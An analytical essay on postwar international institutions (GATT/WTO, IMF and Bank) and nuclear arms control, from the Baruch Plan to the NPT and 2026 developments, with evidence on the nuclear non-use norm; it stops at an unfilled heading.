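The United States also sponsored trade negotiations in those years, but the organization they planned was never established. In March 1948, 53 countries signed the charter of the International Trade Organization in Havana. It included rules on stabilising commodity prices and protecting new industries, which Latin American countries had asked for at Bretton Woods. Protectionists in Congress thought the charter opened American markets too far, while many business groups objected that it allowed foreign governments too many exceptions. Facing opposition from both, President Harry Truman gave up seeking congressional approval in 1950.

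Truman could accept the GATT without a vote in Congress, because Congress had already authorised the president to cut tariffs in exchange for cuts abroad. Governments also applied many of the GATT's rules only as far as their existing laws allowed, so few legislatures had to repeal anything. The GATT had no staff of its own. The committee preparing the International Trade Organization supplied them until the 1990s.

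By the time members created the WTO in 1995, eight rounds of negotiation under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) had cut rich countries' average tariffs on industrial goods from over 20% to under 5%. But under GATT, any member, including the losing side, could block a ruling in a dispute. Under the WTO, a ruling stands unless every member rejects it, and the losing side can appeal to a standing Appellate Body of seven judges.

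More than 100 governments replaced the GATT in peacetime, even though they customarily decided by consensus. The United States and the European Community withdrew from the old agreement and joined the new one. Countries that refused to join would have lost guaranteed access to the two largest markets, so refusing no longer preserved the old rules. Members of the UN Security Council cannot do the same, because a new council without Russia or China could not do the work of the current one.

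The new court constrained the United States for a time. In December 2003 President George W. Bush lifted steel tariffs after the Appellate Body ruled against them, accepting real political damage. However, the European Union had also threatened to retaliate against $2.2 billion of American exports. Later administrations complained that the judges were making law. Because appointments need consensus, the United States could block them, and in December 2019 the body fell below the three judges it needs to hear a case. A government that loses can now appeal to a court with no judges, which leaves the dispute unresolved.

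### Which choices depended on the moment

Congress probably settled in advance the size of the Fund and the absence of a new world currency. A reviewer writing for the IMF thinks White was right that Congress would never have ratified an artificial currency. American experts were less united, and *International Adjustment of Exchange Rates*, a wartime paper on American policy, recommended either a fund or a clearing union. Keynes's plan might therefore have had a chance inside the administration, but legislators who later haggled over a $3.75 billion loan to Britain would hardly have accepted a possible liability of $26 billion. Bancor, Keynes's proposed currency, would have been the most significant change, since reserves could have grown without adding claims on American gold, but it was also among the least likely.

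Inviting everyone was more a matter of choice. Keynes wanted Britain and the United States to write the rules and admit others afterwards, to avoid the "confused counsels" of a conference. New York bankers wanted to stabilise only a few major currencies. White and his superior, Henry Morgenthau, insisted on wide consultation, and Time reported in 1944 that more than 100 experts from 34 nations had worked on the joint plan. A smaller club might have managed exchange rates just as well, but it would have been less prepared for its later work, which was mostly with countries that Keynes thought would "merely encumber the ground".

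Timing may have mattered most. Keynes doubted that governments would ever agree on a full scheme except in "a single act of creation" at the moment of victory. Congress approved the Fund and the Bank in July 1945, before Japan surrendered, by 345 votes to 18 in the House and 61 to 16 in the Senate. By then Roosevelt was dead and Morgenthau was resigning. Officials closer to the New York banks soon took over, and White left in 1947. If the conference had met in 1947, the United States would have had the same lead in power but sent a delegation with quite different aims.

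The International Trade Organization reached Congress after the war, but this was not its only difference from the Bretton Woods agreements. Tariffs affect particular factories in particular districts, while few voters had a stake in par values. The GATT had also already secured the tariff cuts that American exporters wanted, so they had little to lose if Congress rejected the larger organisation. The delay probably hurt the organisation, but it might have failed in 1945 as well.

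In 1947, 23 countries agreed to the GATT without waiting for the proposed International Trade Organization. Their decision is the best candidate for a choice that mattered and could have gone differently. Without the GATT, the United States would probably have continued to trade tariff cuts with one country at a time, as it had since 1934. Those deals would have given smaller countries far less protection and left no common set of rules for the WTO to take over.

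### The Fund, the Bank and the WTO in 2026

The United States did not include any of the three in its withdrawals of January 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said in April 2025 that the administration was eager to work with the Fund and the Bank if they returned to their core tasks and did less on climate change and gender. That same month the Fund approved a $20 billion loan to Argentina, a political ally of the administration and already the Fund's largest debtor. In June 2025 the Bank ended its long-standing ban on financing nuclear power, as Washington had wanted.

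Voting shares in the Fund lag far behind changes in the world economy. China produces about a sixth of the world's output but has about 6% of the votes. In December 2023 members approved a 50% increase in quotas that left each member's share unchanged. Even that increase missed its first deadline in November 2024, with the United States among those yet to consent. Changing the shares would be harder, because the United States would lose its veto if its share fell by two percentage points.

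The WTO is in much worse condition, although it has more than 160 members and most of them still follow its rules most of the time. In 2025 the United States raised tariffs far above the ceilings it had agreed to and set different rates for different countries, contrary to the rule that members treat each other equally. That December it told the other members that the equal-treatment rule no longer suited the times. The WTO's director-general, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, estimated in 2025 that about 72% of world trade still took place under that rule, down from about 80%. The European Union, China, Japan and dozens of others now use an appeals system that they set up among themselves, without the United States, to replace the Appellate Body.

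## Attempts to control nuclear weapons by agreement

Within a year of the San Francisco conference, the United States proposed that an international body control atomic energy from the uranium mine onward, which went far beyond anything in the UN Charter or the Bretton Woods agreements. Governments never adopted the plan. Instead, they adopted nuclear rules one at a time, beginning in 1957.

### The Acheson-Lilienthal report

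In January 1946 the American secretary of state, James Byrnes, asked his deputy, Dean Acheson, to work out a policy on atomic energy. Acheson turned to five consultants led by David Lilienthal, the head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a large public power company. One was J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the Los Alamos bomb laboratory, and the other three came from business. They spent more than seven weeks almost entirely on this work, touring the atomic plants and questioning scientists and geologists, according to the State Department's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*.

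*A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) concluded that an agreement would fail if it relied on countries promising not to make bombs and letting inspectors check. Mining uranium, enriching it and making plutonium are much the same work whether the product is meant for a power station or a bomb, so an inspector who found an enrichment plant would have to prove what its owners intended. Inspectors would also have to track every batch of material through every plant, while officials might be trying to hide some. Good scientists would not want to spend their careers policing others, and inspectors who did no research would soon know less than the people they were inspecting.

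The consultants proposed taking the dangerous work away from governments. An Atomic Development Authority under the UN would own the uranium and thorium mines, refine the ore, run the plants that made bomb material, and do its own research, including on weapons. Countries could still use isotopes in medicine and run power stations under the Authority's licence. Any mine or enrichment plant in national hands would then be a violation in itself, so inspectors would only have to find it.

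The Authority would spread its plants among countries in a "strategic balance", so that if the system collapsed and each government seized the plants on its soil, no country would be far ahead. But this would also have put plants in countries that had none, so a collapse might have left more states close to a bomb than if there had been no agreement.

The plan relied on the Authority "denaturing" the fuel for national power stations, which meant mixing in other forms of the same element to make it useless for bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a history written partly with AI in mind, argue that denaturing is technically impossible. They are right in practice about plutonium, but the claim is too strong for uranium, because most power reactors run on fuel too weak for a bomb, and a country would need an enrichment plant to strengthen it.

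### Baruch's changes and the Soviet reply

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch insisted on changing it first. Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered with a proposal that began with disarmament.

| | Acheson-Lilienthal report, March 1946 | Baruch Plan, 14 June 1946 | Soviet proposal, 19 June 1946 |
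|---|---|---|---|
| Mines and refineries | The Authority owns and runs them | Private firms may run them under the Authority's supervision | Governments keep them |
| American bombs | Handed over in stages once the Authority exists | Kept until controls and punishments are working | Destroyed within three months |
| Violations | No set punishment; a seized plant serves as a warning | "Immediate, swift, and sure punishment" | Each country punishes offenders under its own laws |
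| Security Council veto | Not addressed | Abolished for atomic matters | Kept |

Baruch's main dispute with the Soviets was over the veto, although, as Zaidi and Dafoe point out, the veto probably had little strategic value. The only real sanction against a great power caught building bombs would be a threat of war, which other countries could make without a Security Council vote. But the Soviets were usually in the minority on the Council, so the veto mattered to them for much more than atomic energy. A year earlier the United States had itself insisted on a veto over any use of force.

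The order of the steps mattered more, because each government proposed that the other take the risk first. Baruch wanted to begin with a survey of raw materials, including Soviet ones. If the arrangement had then broken down, the United States would still have had its bombs and would have known where the Soviet uranium was. Under Gromyko's plan, a breakdown after three months would have left the United States without bombs, while the Soviets would have revealed very little. An American draft of December 1945 had let the stages overlap, which might have been a basis for compromise, but Baruch's plan did not allow this.

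### How the talks ended

UN records show that talks on the Baruch Plan reached a stalemate and that a formal veto followed eighteen months later. Some accounts describe a Soviet veto in 1946, while others describe talks that stalled.

On 30 December 1946 the Atomic Energy Commission, where no member had a veto, adopted a report based on Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Commission's chairman sent the report to the Security Council the next day, and members were still discussing it there in February, according to the UN's *Security Council Official Records* (1947). Zaidi and Dafoe instead place the vote in the Security Council and describe the abstentions as an effective veto. The abstentions meant that the plan lacked Soviet consent, without which it was pointless.

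The Commission spent another year and a half adding detail to the majority's plan. In its third report, of May 1948, it admitted deadlock and recommended suspending its own work.

On 22 June 1948 the Security Council voted on an American resolution to approve all three reports. Nine members voted in favour, and the Soviet Union and Ukraine voted against. Because the Soviet Union was a permanent member, its vote formally vetoed the Council's approval of the plan, though there was no treaty yet to sign. The Canadian delegate called it a veto on the spot (UN Security Council, *Security Council Official Records*, 1948).

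American officials had expected the Soviet veto. The State Department's instructions to the American delegation, published as *The Secretary of State to the United States Representative*, described a Soviet vote in favour as unlikely. The department wanted the debate to finish before July, because Ukraine and then the Soviet Union would chair the Council over the summer. One stated aim was to show the world that the majority's proposals were sound and that the Soviets had refused them. If the Soviets vetoed the resolution, another member was to propose simply sending the reports to the General Assembly. Canada did so within minutes. Gromyko denied that this was a procedural question, but he abstained and let the resolution pass.

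The Council's president, a Syrian, pointed out that the veto had also defeated the proposal to suspend the Commission, so the Commission had to continue. That November the Assembly told it to keep working. On 29 July 1949 the Commission gave up and passed the problem back to the permanent members. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August.

The chance to adopt the 1946 plan probably ended, at the latest, with the Soviet test in August 1949, though most of the hope had gone by the end of 1946. Until the test, only the United States had bombs, so only it would have had to give them up. Afterwards, two rivals would have had to disarm together, and neither could have been sure how much plutonium the other had hidden.

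### Was agreement ever possible?

Zaidi and Dafoe think any one of several causes would have been enough to make the talks fail. In their account, the American government had lost whatever hope it had of an agreement by the middle of 1946 and kept talking for propaganda, while the Soviets wanted to embarrass the United States and learn about its bomb programme. The American instructions of 1948 fit this account. The evidence about American motives is better than the evidence about Soviet ones, since historians have had much less access to Soviet records.

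The early American offers look more sincere. The consultants of 1946 seem to have believed their plan could work. Byrnes adopted a cooperative approach in December 1945 after finding that the bomb did not help him in negotiations with Moscow. Baruch's motives are harder to judge. He may have wanted to be more than a "messenger boy" for someone else's report, or to protect the United States if the plan failed. One historian thinks he designed the plan as propaganda.

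The Soviet Union wanted to ban atomic bombs before controlling the materials used to make them, but a ban on possessing bombs would have been impossible to check without tracking uranium. Dmitry Manuilsky, the Ukrainian delegate, defended the Soviet position by comparing the American plan to a city that tried to stop the slaughter of cattle by first regulating the ore used for butchers' knives. He also noted that governments had outlawed chemical warfare without first controlling the chemical industry. However, the 1925 treaty on gas banned only its use, and many countries kept stocks in case others broke it. Manuilsky's objection about secrecy was stronger. The Commission was relying on technical evidence from the United States, which let no UN expert into its military plants.

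Secrecy also distorted what the two sides thought they were trading. Barnard and colleagues warned that even theoretical knowledge could speed up a rival's bomb, so the Americans meant to release it gradually and with conditions. But the Soviets already had some of what the Americans were offering. Their spies, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs at Los Alamos, had given Moscow the design of the plutonium bomb, which the Soviets closely copied for their first test. News of a Soviet spy ring in Canada broke in February 1946, and that August Congress passed a law that cut off most atomic information even to Britain.

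The Soviet bomb programme was probably the biggest obstacle to agreement. Stalin made it a crash programme on 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima and ten months before Baruch presented the American plan. To accept that plan, Stalin would have had to halt the programme and admit foreign officials to a closed country, in return for a promise that the United States would disarm later. Meanwhile the American stockpile grew from under 20 bombs in 1947 to over 100 in 1949. The wide gap in power gave the Soviet Union a strong reason to catch up, whereas Ikenberry thinks such a gap helps a leading state to strike a bargain.

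An earlier chance came in 1944, when the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell the Soviets about the bomb before it was ready, but both refused. That September two senior American science officials, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, warned that other countries could catch up within four years. The Soviets took almost five, yet their test still surprised most American military planners. Telling the Soviets in 1944 might have reduced mistrust, but Stalin already knew of the project from his spies and would still have wanted a bomb. A milder plan than Baruch's might have kept the talks going longer, but it probably would not have prevented an arms race.

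### Inspection without ownership

Governments later built their nuclear rules on the method that Lilienthal's consultants had rejected, leaving plants and mines in national hands and relying on inspection. In December 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed an international agency that would collect bomb material from the nuclear powers and lend it out for peaceful use. By the time the agency opened in 1957 as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), its main jobs were to promote nuclear technology and inspect how countries used it.

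In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Letters between Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had taken hours to arrive, so in June 1963 the two governments agreed on a hotline, a direct teleprinter link between Washington and Moscow. That August they and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear tests except those underground.

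The test ban avoided the problem of inspection by leaving out underground tests. Talks since 1958 had stalled over how many visits foreign inspectors could make each year to check suspicious tremors. The Americans asked for at least seven, and the Soviets offered three at most. Other countries can detect a blast in the air from outside, so the narrower ban needed no visits, and negotiators finished it in under two weeks. *30 years later* (Hall, 2026) credits public protest over the effects of testing on health and the environment. The protest helps to explain why governments wanted a ban, but the crisis and the narrower terms better explain why they could agree on one in 1963. Testing continued underground, so the treaty did little to slow the arms race.

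### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 divides its members into two groups. The five that had tested a bomb before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) may keep their nuclear weapons but must not help others to get them. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept IAEA inspection of their nuclear material. In return, they may use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes, and the five promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The treaty came into force in 1970 for 25 years, and in 1995 the members extended it indefinitely. Any member can leave with three months' notice.

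IAEA inspectors check a plant much as an auditor checks a warehouse. If the plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 900 kg and ships out 850 kg, it should hold 150 kg. If the inspectors measure only 142 kg, then 8 kg is missing, which the IAEA treats as enough for one bomb.

Measurements of nuclear material are never exact. Suppose a large plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and the annual balance has a standard error of 1% of that, or 80 kg. To keep false alarms to 5%, inspectors would have to ignore any shortfall below about 132 kg. They would have a 95% chance of detecting a theft only if it reached about 263 kg, enough for more than 30 bombs. Inspectors therefore also use cameras, seals and more frequent checks, and few countries have a plant this large. Still, difficulties like this made the consultants of 1946 want to take such plants out of national control.

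Inspectors also have to know where to look. Before the 1990s they mostly visited sites that governments had declared to them. Iraq, a member of the treaty, ran a secret weapons programme that became known only after its defeat in 1991. In 1997 the IAEA's board approved a stronger agreement, the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access. Countries can choose whether to sign it.

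In March 1963 Kennedy warned that a president in the 1970s might face a world with 15, 20 or 25 nuclear-armed nations. In 2026 there are nine: the five recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them before joining the treaty in 1991. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, three years before its first test. No country outside the five has tested a bomb while a member of the treaty.

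Kennedy was warning about what would happen if efforts to stop the spread failed, so the difference between the 25 nuclear states he feared and today's nine does not measure the effect of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries that never wanted a bomb gave up little by joining. The United States had also promised to protect allies such as West Germany and Japan, and it pressed South Korea and Taiwan to stop their weapons work in the 1970s. The treaty probably made this pressure easier to apply, and it gave countries a way to check on their neighbours. It likely deserves some of the credit for limiting the spread, but nobody can say how much.

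Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty cannot easily fix its unequal bargain. An amendment needs a majority that includes all five recognised nuclear powers and every treaty member on the IAEA's board, so any one of them can block it. As with the UN Charter, governments have left the text alone and added other agreements around it.

### Limits on the two largest arsenals

From 1972 Washington and Moscow also agreed to limit their own weapons. The first agreement froze the number of missile launchers, which each side could count by satellite, but not the number of warheads. Both then put several warheads on each missile, and the world's stockpile grew until it reached about 70,000 warheads in 1986. A 1987 treaty abolished a whole class of land-based missiles, and treaties from 1991 onward reduced long-range weapons and let each country's inspectors visit the other's bases.

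| Agreement | In force from | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA Statute | 1957 | In force |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | 1963 | In force |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1970 | In force, with no end date |
| Limits on missile defences (ABM Treaty) | 1972 | Ended when the United States left in 2002 |
| Ban on medium-range land-based missiles (INF Treaty) | 1988 | Ended when the United States left in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating |
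| New START | 2011 | Expired in February 2026 |

The agreements open to all countries have lasted much better than those between the two largest powers. Part of the reason is that a treaty between two countries ends when either leaves, whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty survived North Korea's departure. The two-country treaties also limited weapons that their members still wanted, while most members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty agreed not to acquire weapons they did not have.

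### Crises as windows

The hotline and the test ban followed the Cuban crisis within ten months, though the same leaders had failed to agree before it. Later rules often followed a fright or a failure too. The United States and other exporters of nuclear technology began coordinating their controls after India exploded a device in 1974, and the IAEA tightened inspections after the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme. The 1987 missile treaty came four years after a NATO exercise that Soviet leaders may have feared was cover for an attack, though historians disagree about how close that came to war.

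Other cases fit this pattern less well. Eisenhower proposed the IAEA without any such crisis, and China's first test in 1964 and worries about West Germany did more than the Cuban missile crisis to produce the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Many close calls led to no agreement. But governments agreed on lasting nuclear rules without another world war, so the 1940s were not the only opportunity. Later opportunities were more limited, and governments used them to make smaller agreements that left national arsenals in place.

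### Nuclear rules in late 2026

The New START treaty limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each. It expired in February 2026, leaving the two countries without an agreed limit on such weapons for the first time in decades. Russia had offered to keep the main limits for a time, but the United States wanted a better agreement that included China. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. Six months later, a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that there was no dialogue at all (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026).

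China has little reason to join the United States and Russia in limiting warheads. It has more than 600, while the other two are each believed to have more than 5,000, according to the Associated Press's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). If all three halved their arsenals, China would have about 300 warheads and the others about 2,500 each. A common ceiling of 1,500 would let China more than double its stock while the others made deep cuts. Because the arsenals are so unequal, no formula can both cut them by the same percentage and hold all three countries to the same limit.

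Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November and declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date and announced no arms control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Croucher (2026) notes with some scorn in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* that the sentence about nuclear war comes from Reagan and Gorbachev in 1985. All five recognised nuclear powers had repeated it in January 2022, seven weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine. Such statements may support the norm against using nuclear weapons, but they do not limit any country's arsenal.

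The members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended their 2026 review conference on 22 May without an agreed document, for the third time in a row. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) describes a dispute over a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on keeping the sentence, but Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, called a third failure "disastrous for this regime".

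That may be too gloomy, because the treaty binds its members whether or not a conference agrees on a text. Conferences in 1980, 1990 and 2005 also ended without an agreed final document. In *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, Goodman (2026) notes that the last three all deadlocked over a single regional issue and thinks the conferences should not focus on such disputes. The attacks on Iran are a more serious problem for the treaty than a missing document. A country that accepts inspection expects to be safer for it, but two nuclear-armed states bombed sites under IAEA safeguards.

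The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1996 would prohibit underground tests as well. A 179th country recently ratified it, according to Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026), but it is still not in force. All 44 listed countries with nuclear technology must ratify it first. The United States and China are among those that have not, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Even if each of the 44 had an independent 95% chance of ratifying, the chance that all would do so would be only about 10%. The Partial Test Ban needed three ratifications to take effect.

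Governments have mostly stopped testing nuclear weapons. Hall writes that the United States, Russia, Britain and France have held to a moratorium since 1992. France, however, carried out a last series of tests in 1995 and 1996. North Korea, the only country to test in this century, last did so in 2017.

This restraint looks less secure than it did. In late 2025 Trump ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) points out that a different department is responsible for nuclear tests, and later statements by American officials did not settle whether Trump meant explosions or missile flights. Trump also accused Russia and China of testing in secret, which both deny (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*).

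A country can muffle the tremor of a small nuclear test by setting it off in a large underground cavity. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that American scientists have set off conventional explosives in a tunnel to learn how to recognise the signal. The test ban treaty would let members demand an on-site inspection of a suspicious event, but only once the treaty is in force.

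## Evidence on the norm against using nuclear weapons

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since the United States bombed Nagasaki on 9 August 1945, yet the nuclear powers have never accepted a treaty that forbids all use. The United States and others have voted against UN resolutions calling nuclear use illegal. In 1996 the International Court of Justice found nuclear use "generally" unlawful, but could not decide whether it would be unlawful for a state fighting for its survival.

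The non-use norm is the shared expectation that nobody will use nuclear weapons in war. The long record of non-use does not prove that this expectation restrains anyone. Even if the chance of nuclear use had been 1% every year, the world would have had a 44% chance of going 81 years without it. Better evidence comes from what leaders said in private when they considered using nuclear weapons, and from what people choose in experiments.

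### Deterrence, taboo or tradition

Deterrence is the usual explanation, but it fits some cases much better than others. A country that expects a nuclear reply has a selfish reason not to strike first. This fits how the United States and the Soviet Union treated each other from the late 1950s, when Soviet weapons began to threaten American cities. It does much less to explain why the United States lost in Vietnam, and the Soviet Union in Afghanistan, without using nuclear weapons against opponents who had none. British nuclear weapons also did not deter Argentina from invading the Falkland Islands in 1982.

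Tannenwald (1999), in *The Nuclear Taboo*, argues that a moral prohibition has also restrained leaders. Some believe that using nuclear weapons is wrong, while others don't but fear the reaction of people who do. She studied the reasons US officials gave each other during wars in which the United States had little reason to fear nuclear retaliation. If they had discussed only targets, stockpiles and the risk of a wider war, she would not have needed a norm to explain their restraint.

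Paul (2009), in *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons*, describes non-use as a tradition, which is weaker than a taboo. He argues that leaders hold back because a nuclear attack would be so horrific that it would badly damage their country's reputation. In *Taboo or tradition?* (2010), he objects that a taboo forbids even discussing the act, but nuclear states write plans for nuclear use and have considered it in many crises. He also thinks these states could abandon the tradition if circumstances were serious enough.

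A leader who doesn't use the bomb for fear of disapproval is consistent with both theories. The theories differ about a leader who could use it in secret or without losing standing, because someone who thought it wrong would still refuse.

### Korea

American leaders faced no norm against using nuclear weapons in 1945. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, later wrote that the atomic bomb had seemed as legitimate as any other explosive weapon. Five years later, when China entered the Korean War and drove American troops back, officials were much more hesitant to use it. A State Department official warned in November 1950 that even if atomic bombs achieved no more than conventional ones, the effect on world opinion would be "vastly different". When President Truman let slip at a press conference that the bomb was under consideration, the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, rushed to Washington.

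The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who headed the American armed forces, also had military reasons for restraint. They had too few bombs to risk using in Asia those they might need in Europe, they saw few good targets in Korea, and they worried that an indecisive atomic attack would make the bomb less frightening elsewhere. Tannenwald suspects that attitudes to the bomb influenced these judgements, because officers who wanted to use it tended to find more suitable targets than those who opposed it. But seeing no targets was also a good reason to oppose using it. Truman's reluctance had limits, and in April 1951 Washington authorised General Matthew Ridgway, the new commander in Korea, to retaliate with atomic weapons against a major Chinese air attack from outside Korea.

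The National Security Council's minutes from 1953 are the best evidence that leaders felt constrained by a norm, because they record private remarks by people who wanted to be rid of it and had no obvious reason to invent it in front of their colleagues. The United States then had more than 1,000 nuclear weapons, and President Eisenhower's council held seven discussions that spring about using them in Korea. On 31 March Eisenhower agreed with his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that they would have to destroy "the tabu which surrounds the use of atomic weapons". Dulles admitted that "in the present state of world opinion we could not use an A-bomb".

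But in May the council approved a plan to attack China with atomic weapons if the truce talks collapsed. A few weeks later China accepted terms. Tannenwald thinks the norm prevented a casual decision to use the bomb and gained time. That seems right, but nobody knows whether Eisenhower would have carried out the plan if the talks had failed.

### Vietnam and the Gulf

By the 1960s some officials opposed nuclear use on principle. Robert McNamara, defence secretary under Kennedy and Johnson, repeatedly claimed that he had advised both presidents never to use nuclear weapons first. A White House memo of September 1967 listed seven ways to speed up the war in Vietnam. The last, described as "virtually unthinkable", was to create a wasteland with small nuclear weapons.

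In 1965, the weapons physicist Samuel Cohen described to State Department planners hypothetical weapons in which a nuclear explosion would only propel metal projectiles or conventional explosives, so the effects on the target would be conventional. The planners opposed them, even a version in which the explosion would take place in the United States. If Cohen's later account is accurate, their objection extended to any nuclear explosion used as a weapon, regardless of how much damage it did.

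Officials also had practical reasons for restraint. They feared that nuclear strikes on North Vietnam could bring China into the war, and that the United States might then need nuclear weapons to defeat China. They worried about foreign reactions too. George Ball, a senior diplomat, warned Johnson that if the United States used nuclear weapons against China, others would accuse it of using them only on non-white people. In 1997 McNamara insisted that world opinion had played no part. Tannenwald finds this hard to believe, but takes it as a sign of how strongly McNamara thought nuclear use was wrong.

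President Nixon had few such scruples. His adviser Henry Kissinger helped draw up a plan, called Duck Hook, for a massive attack on North Vietnam in the autumn of 1969, including possible nuclear strikes on supply routes. Nixon cancelled it after huge protests that October, but the protesters opposed the whole war, so they might have stopped a purely conventional version too. Nixon later said that he had considered using nuclear weapons to end the war, while Kissinger denied that the government had ever considered using them in any specific crisis. Tannenwald sees little reason to think Nixon would have refused if he could have used them secretly. Nixon's case therefore supports Paul's theory at least as well as hers.

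In the 1991 Gulf War, the United States fought Iraq, which had chemical weapons but no nuclear ones. President George H. W. Bush privately decided in December 1990 not to answer a chemical attack with nuclear or chemical weapons, while American officials deliberately kept Iraq uncertain about how the United States would respond. Asked about nuclear options, Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, replied, "Let's not even think about nukes." This is weaker evidence than the 1953 minutes, because the United States could win without the bomb and so gave up little by not using it. Powell also wrote in his memoirs that, according to a study he had ordered, seriously damaging a single Iraqi armoured division would take a considerable number of small nuclear weapons.

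The private records are nearly all American. Tannenwald acknowledges that the United States may be an easier case for her theory than a dictatorship, where leaders have less to fear from the public.

### What the public would accept

If public opinion restrained these leaders, we would expect most people to firmly oppose nuclear use. Press, Sagan and Valentino tested this in *Atomic Aversion* (2013) with a scenario in which al-Qaeda was building an atomic bomb in Syria. Americans read that the United States could attack the site with conventional or nuclear weapons, and that both would kill the same number of civilians. Only the chances of success differed between randomly assigned groups. When each weapon had a 90% chance of destroying the target, about a fifth of people preferred the nuclear one. When the conventional weapon's chance was only 45%, about half did. Many people disliked the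 nuclear option, but not enough to give up a large military advantage.

For a harder test, Sagan and Valentino (2017), in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, recreated Truman's choice of 1945. In July 2015 a representative sample of Americans read a mock news story about a war that began when Iran attacked an American warship. The president could send troops to Tehran, at a likely cost of 20,000 American lives, or bomb an Iranian city to shock Iran into surrendering. Each group read about a different kind of bombing:

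| Proposed attack on the city | Iranian civilians killed | Share who preferred it to the invasion |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 100,000 | 67% |
| Nuclear | 100,000 | 56% |
| Nuclear | 2,000,000 | 48% |

With the death toll held at 100,000, support was 11 percentage points lower when the weapon was nuclear rather than conventional, which measures how much people disliked the nuclear weapon itself. Multiplying the nuclear death toll by 20 reduced support by only another 8 points. Sagan and Valentino also asked whether people would approve if the president had already ordered the attack, and 60% said yes in both nuclear versions. News reports usually quote this higher figure, but it includes people who would rather have sent troops.

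Ordinary polls seem to show attitudes moving the other way. In August 1945, 85% of Americans approved of the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but by 2015 only 46% thought it had been right, according to Stanford News' *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president's use of nuclear weapons* (2017). *Public opinion between rearmament and crisis of the nuclear taboo* (Battistelli and Farruggia, 2025), which draws on an Italian survey, argues that standard polls capture abstract, rational opinions while scenarios bring out emotional attitudes. A simpler explanation is that people answering the Hiroshima polls did not have to weigh the bombing against the deaths of American soldiers.

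*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) repeated the Iran scenario with 2,957 American adults, varying the number of American soldiers expected to die in the ground war from 100 to 40,000. Opponents of nuclear weapons became more accepting of a strike as that number rose, but even 100 expected deaths produced significant support for killing 2 million civilians. People were also more willing to use the bomb to cut American deaths from 8,000 to zero than from 20,000 to 12,000, though both would save 8,000 soldiers.

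Everyone in the 2026 study was later offered both nuclear strikes at once, one killing 100,000 civilians and the other 2 million. People who had been appalled by the smaller strike could come to accept it as the lesser evil. So officials who give a president a list of options could make a nuclear attack look moderate by including a worse one.

The participants were paid volunteers from an online panel, so their overall level of support may not match the country's. Most groups had about 200 people, so a gap of less than about 10 points between two groups could easily be due to chance. Support was lower in a version of the study that did not mention American deaths, but that version ran a month after the others, and opinions may have changed in the meantime.

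*Too Brutal for War* (Herzog 2026) reports an experiment that randomly varied civilian deaths, effectiveness and the type of weapon at the same time. Civilian deaths mattered most to the American participants, but the type of weapon also had an effect when the other two factors were held constant. The public seems to treat certain weapons as a separate category, as the planners who heard Cohen did, but most people don't treat the distinction as absolute.

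Research outside the United States also finds considerable support for nuclear use. Schwartz (2024) ran experiments in the United States and India, and reported in Lawfare that between 37% and 54% of people supported nuclear attacks even when another country carried them out. Support was no lower for an attack by an ally or partner than for one by their own government. This is a problem for Paul's theory, because it suggests that the attacker's reputation might not suffer much in friendly countries. But none of the targets had nuclear weapons, and people might well be less forgiving of an attack by a rival.

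Russian public approval of using nuclear weapons against NATO has not changed significantly since before the invasion of Ukraine, according to Peace Research Center Prague's *Hope the Russians Love Their Children Too*. Years of official threats have apparently neither raised nor lowered it.

### Why leaders might be more cautious

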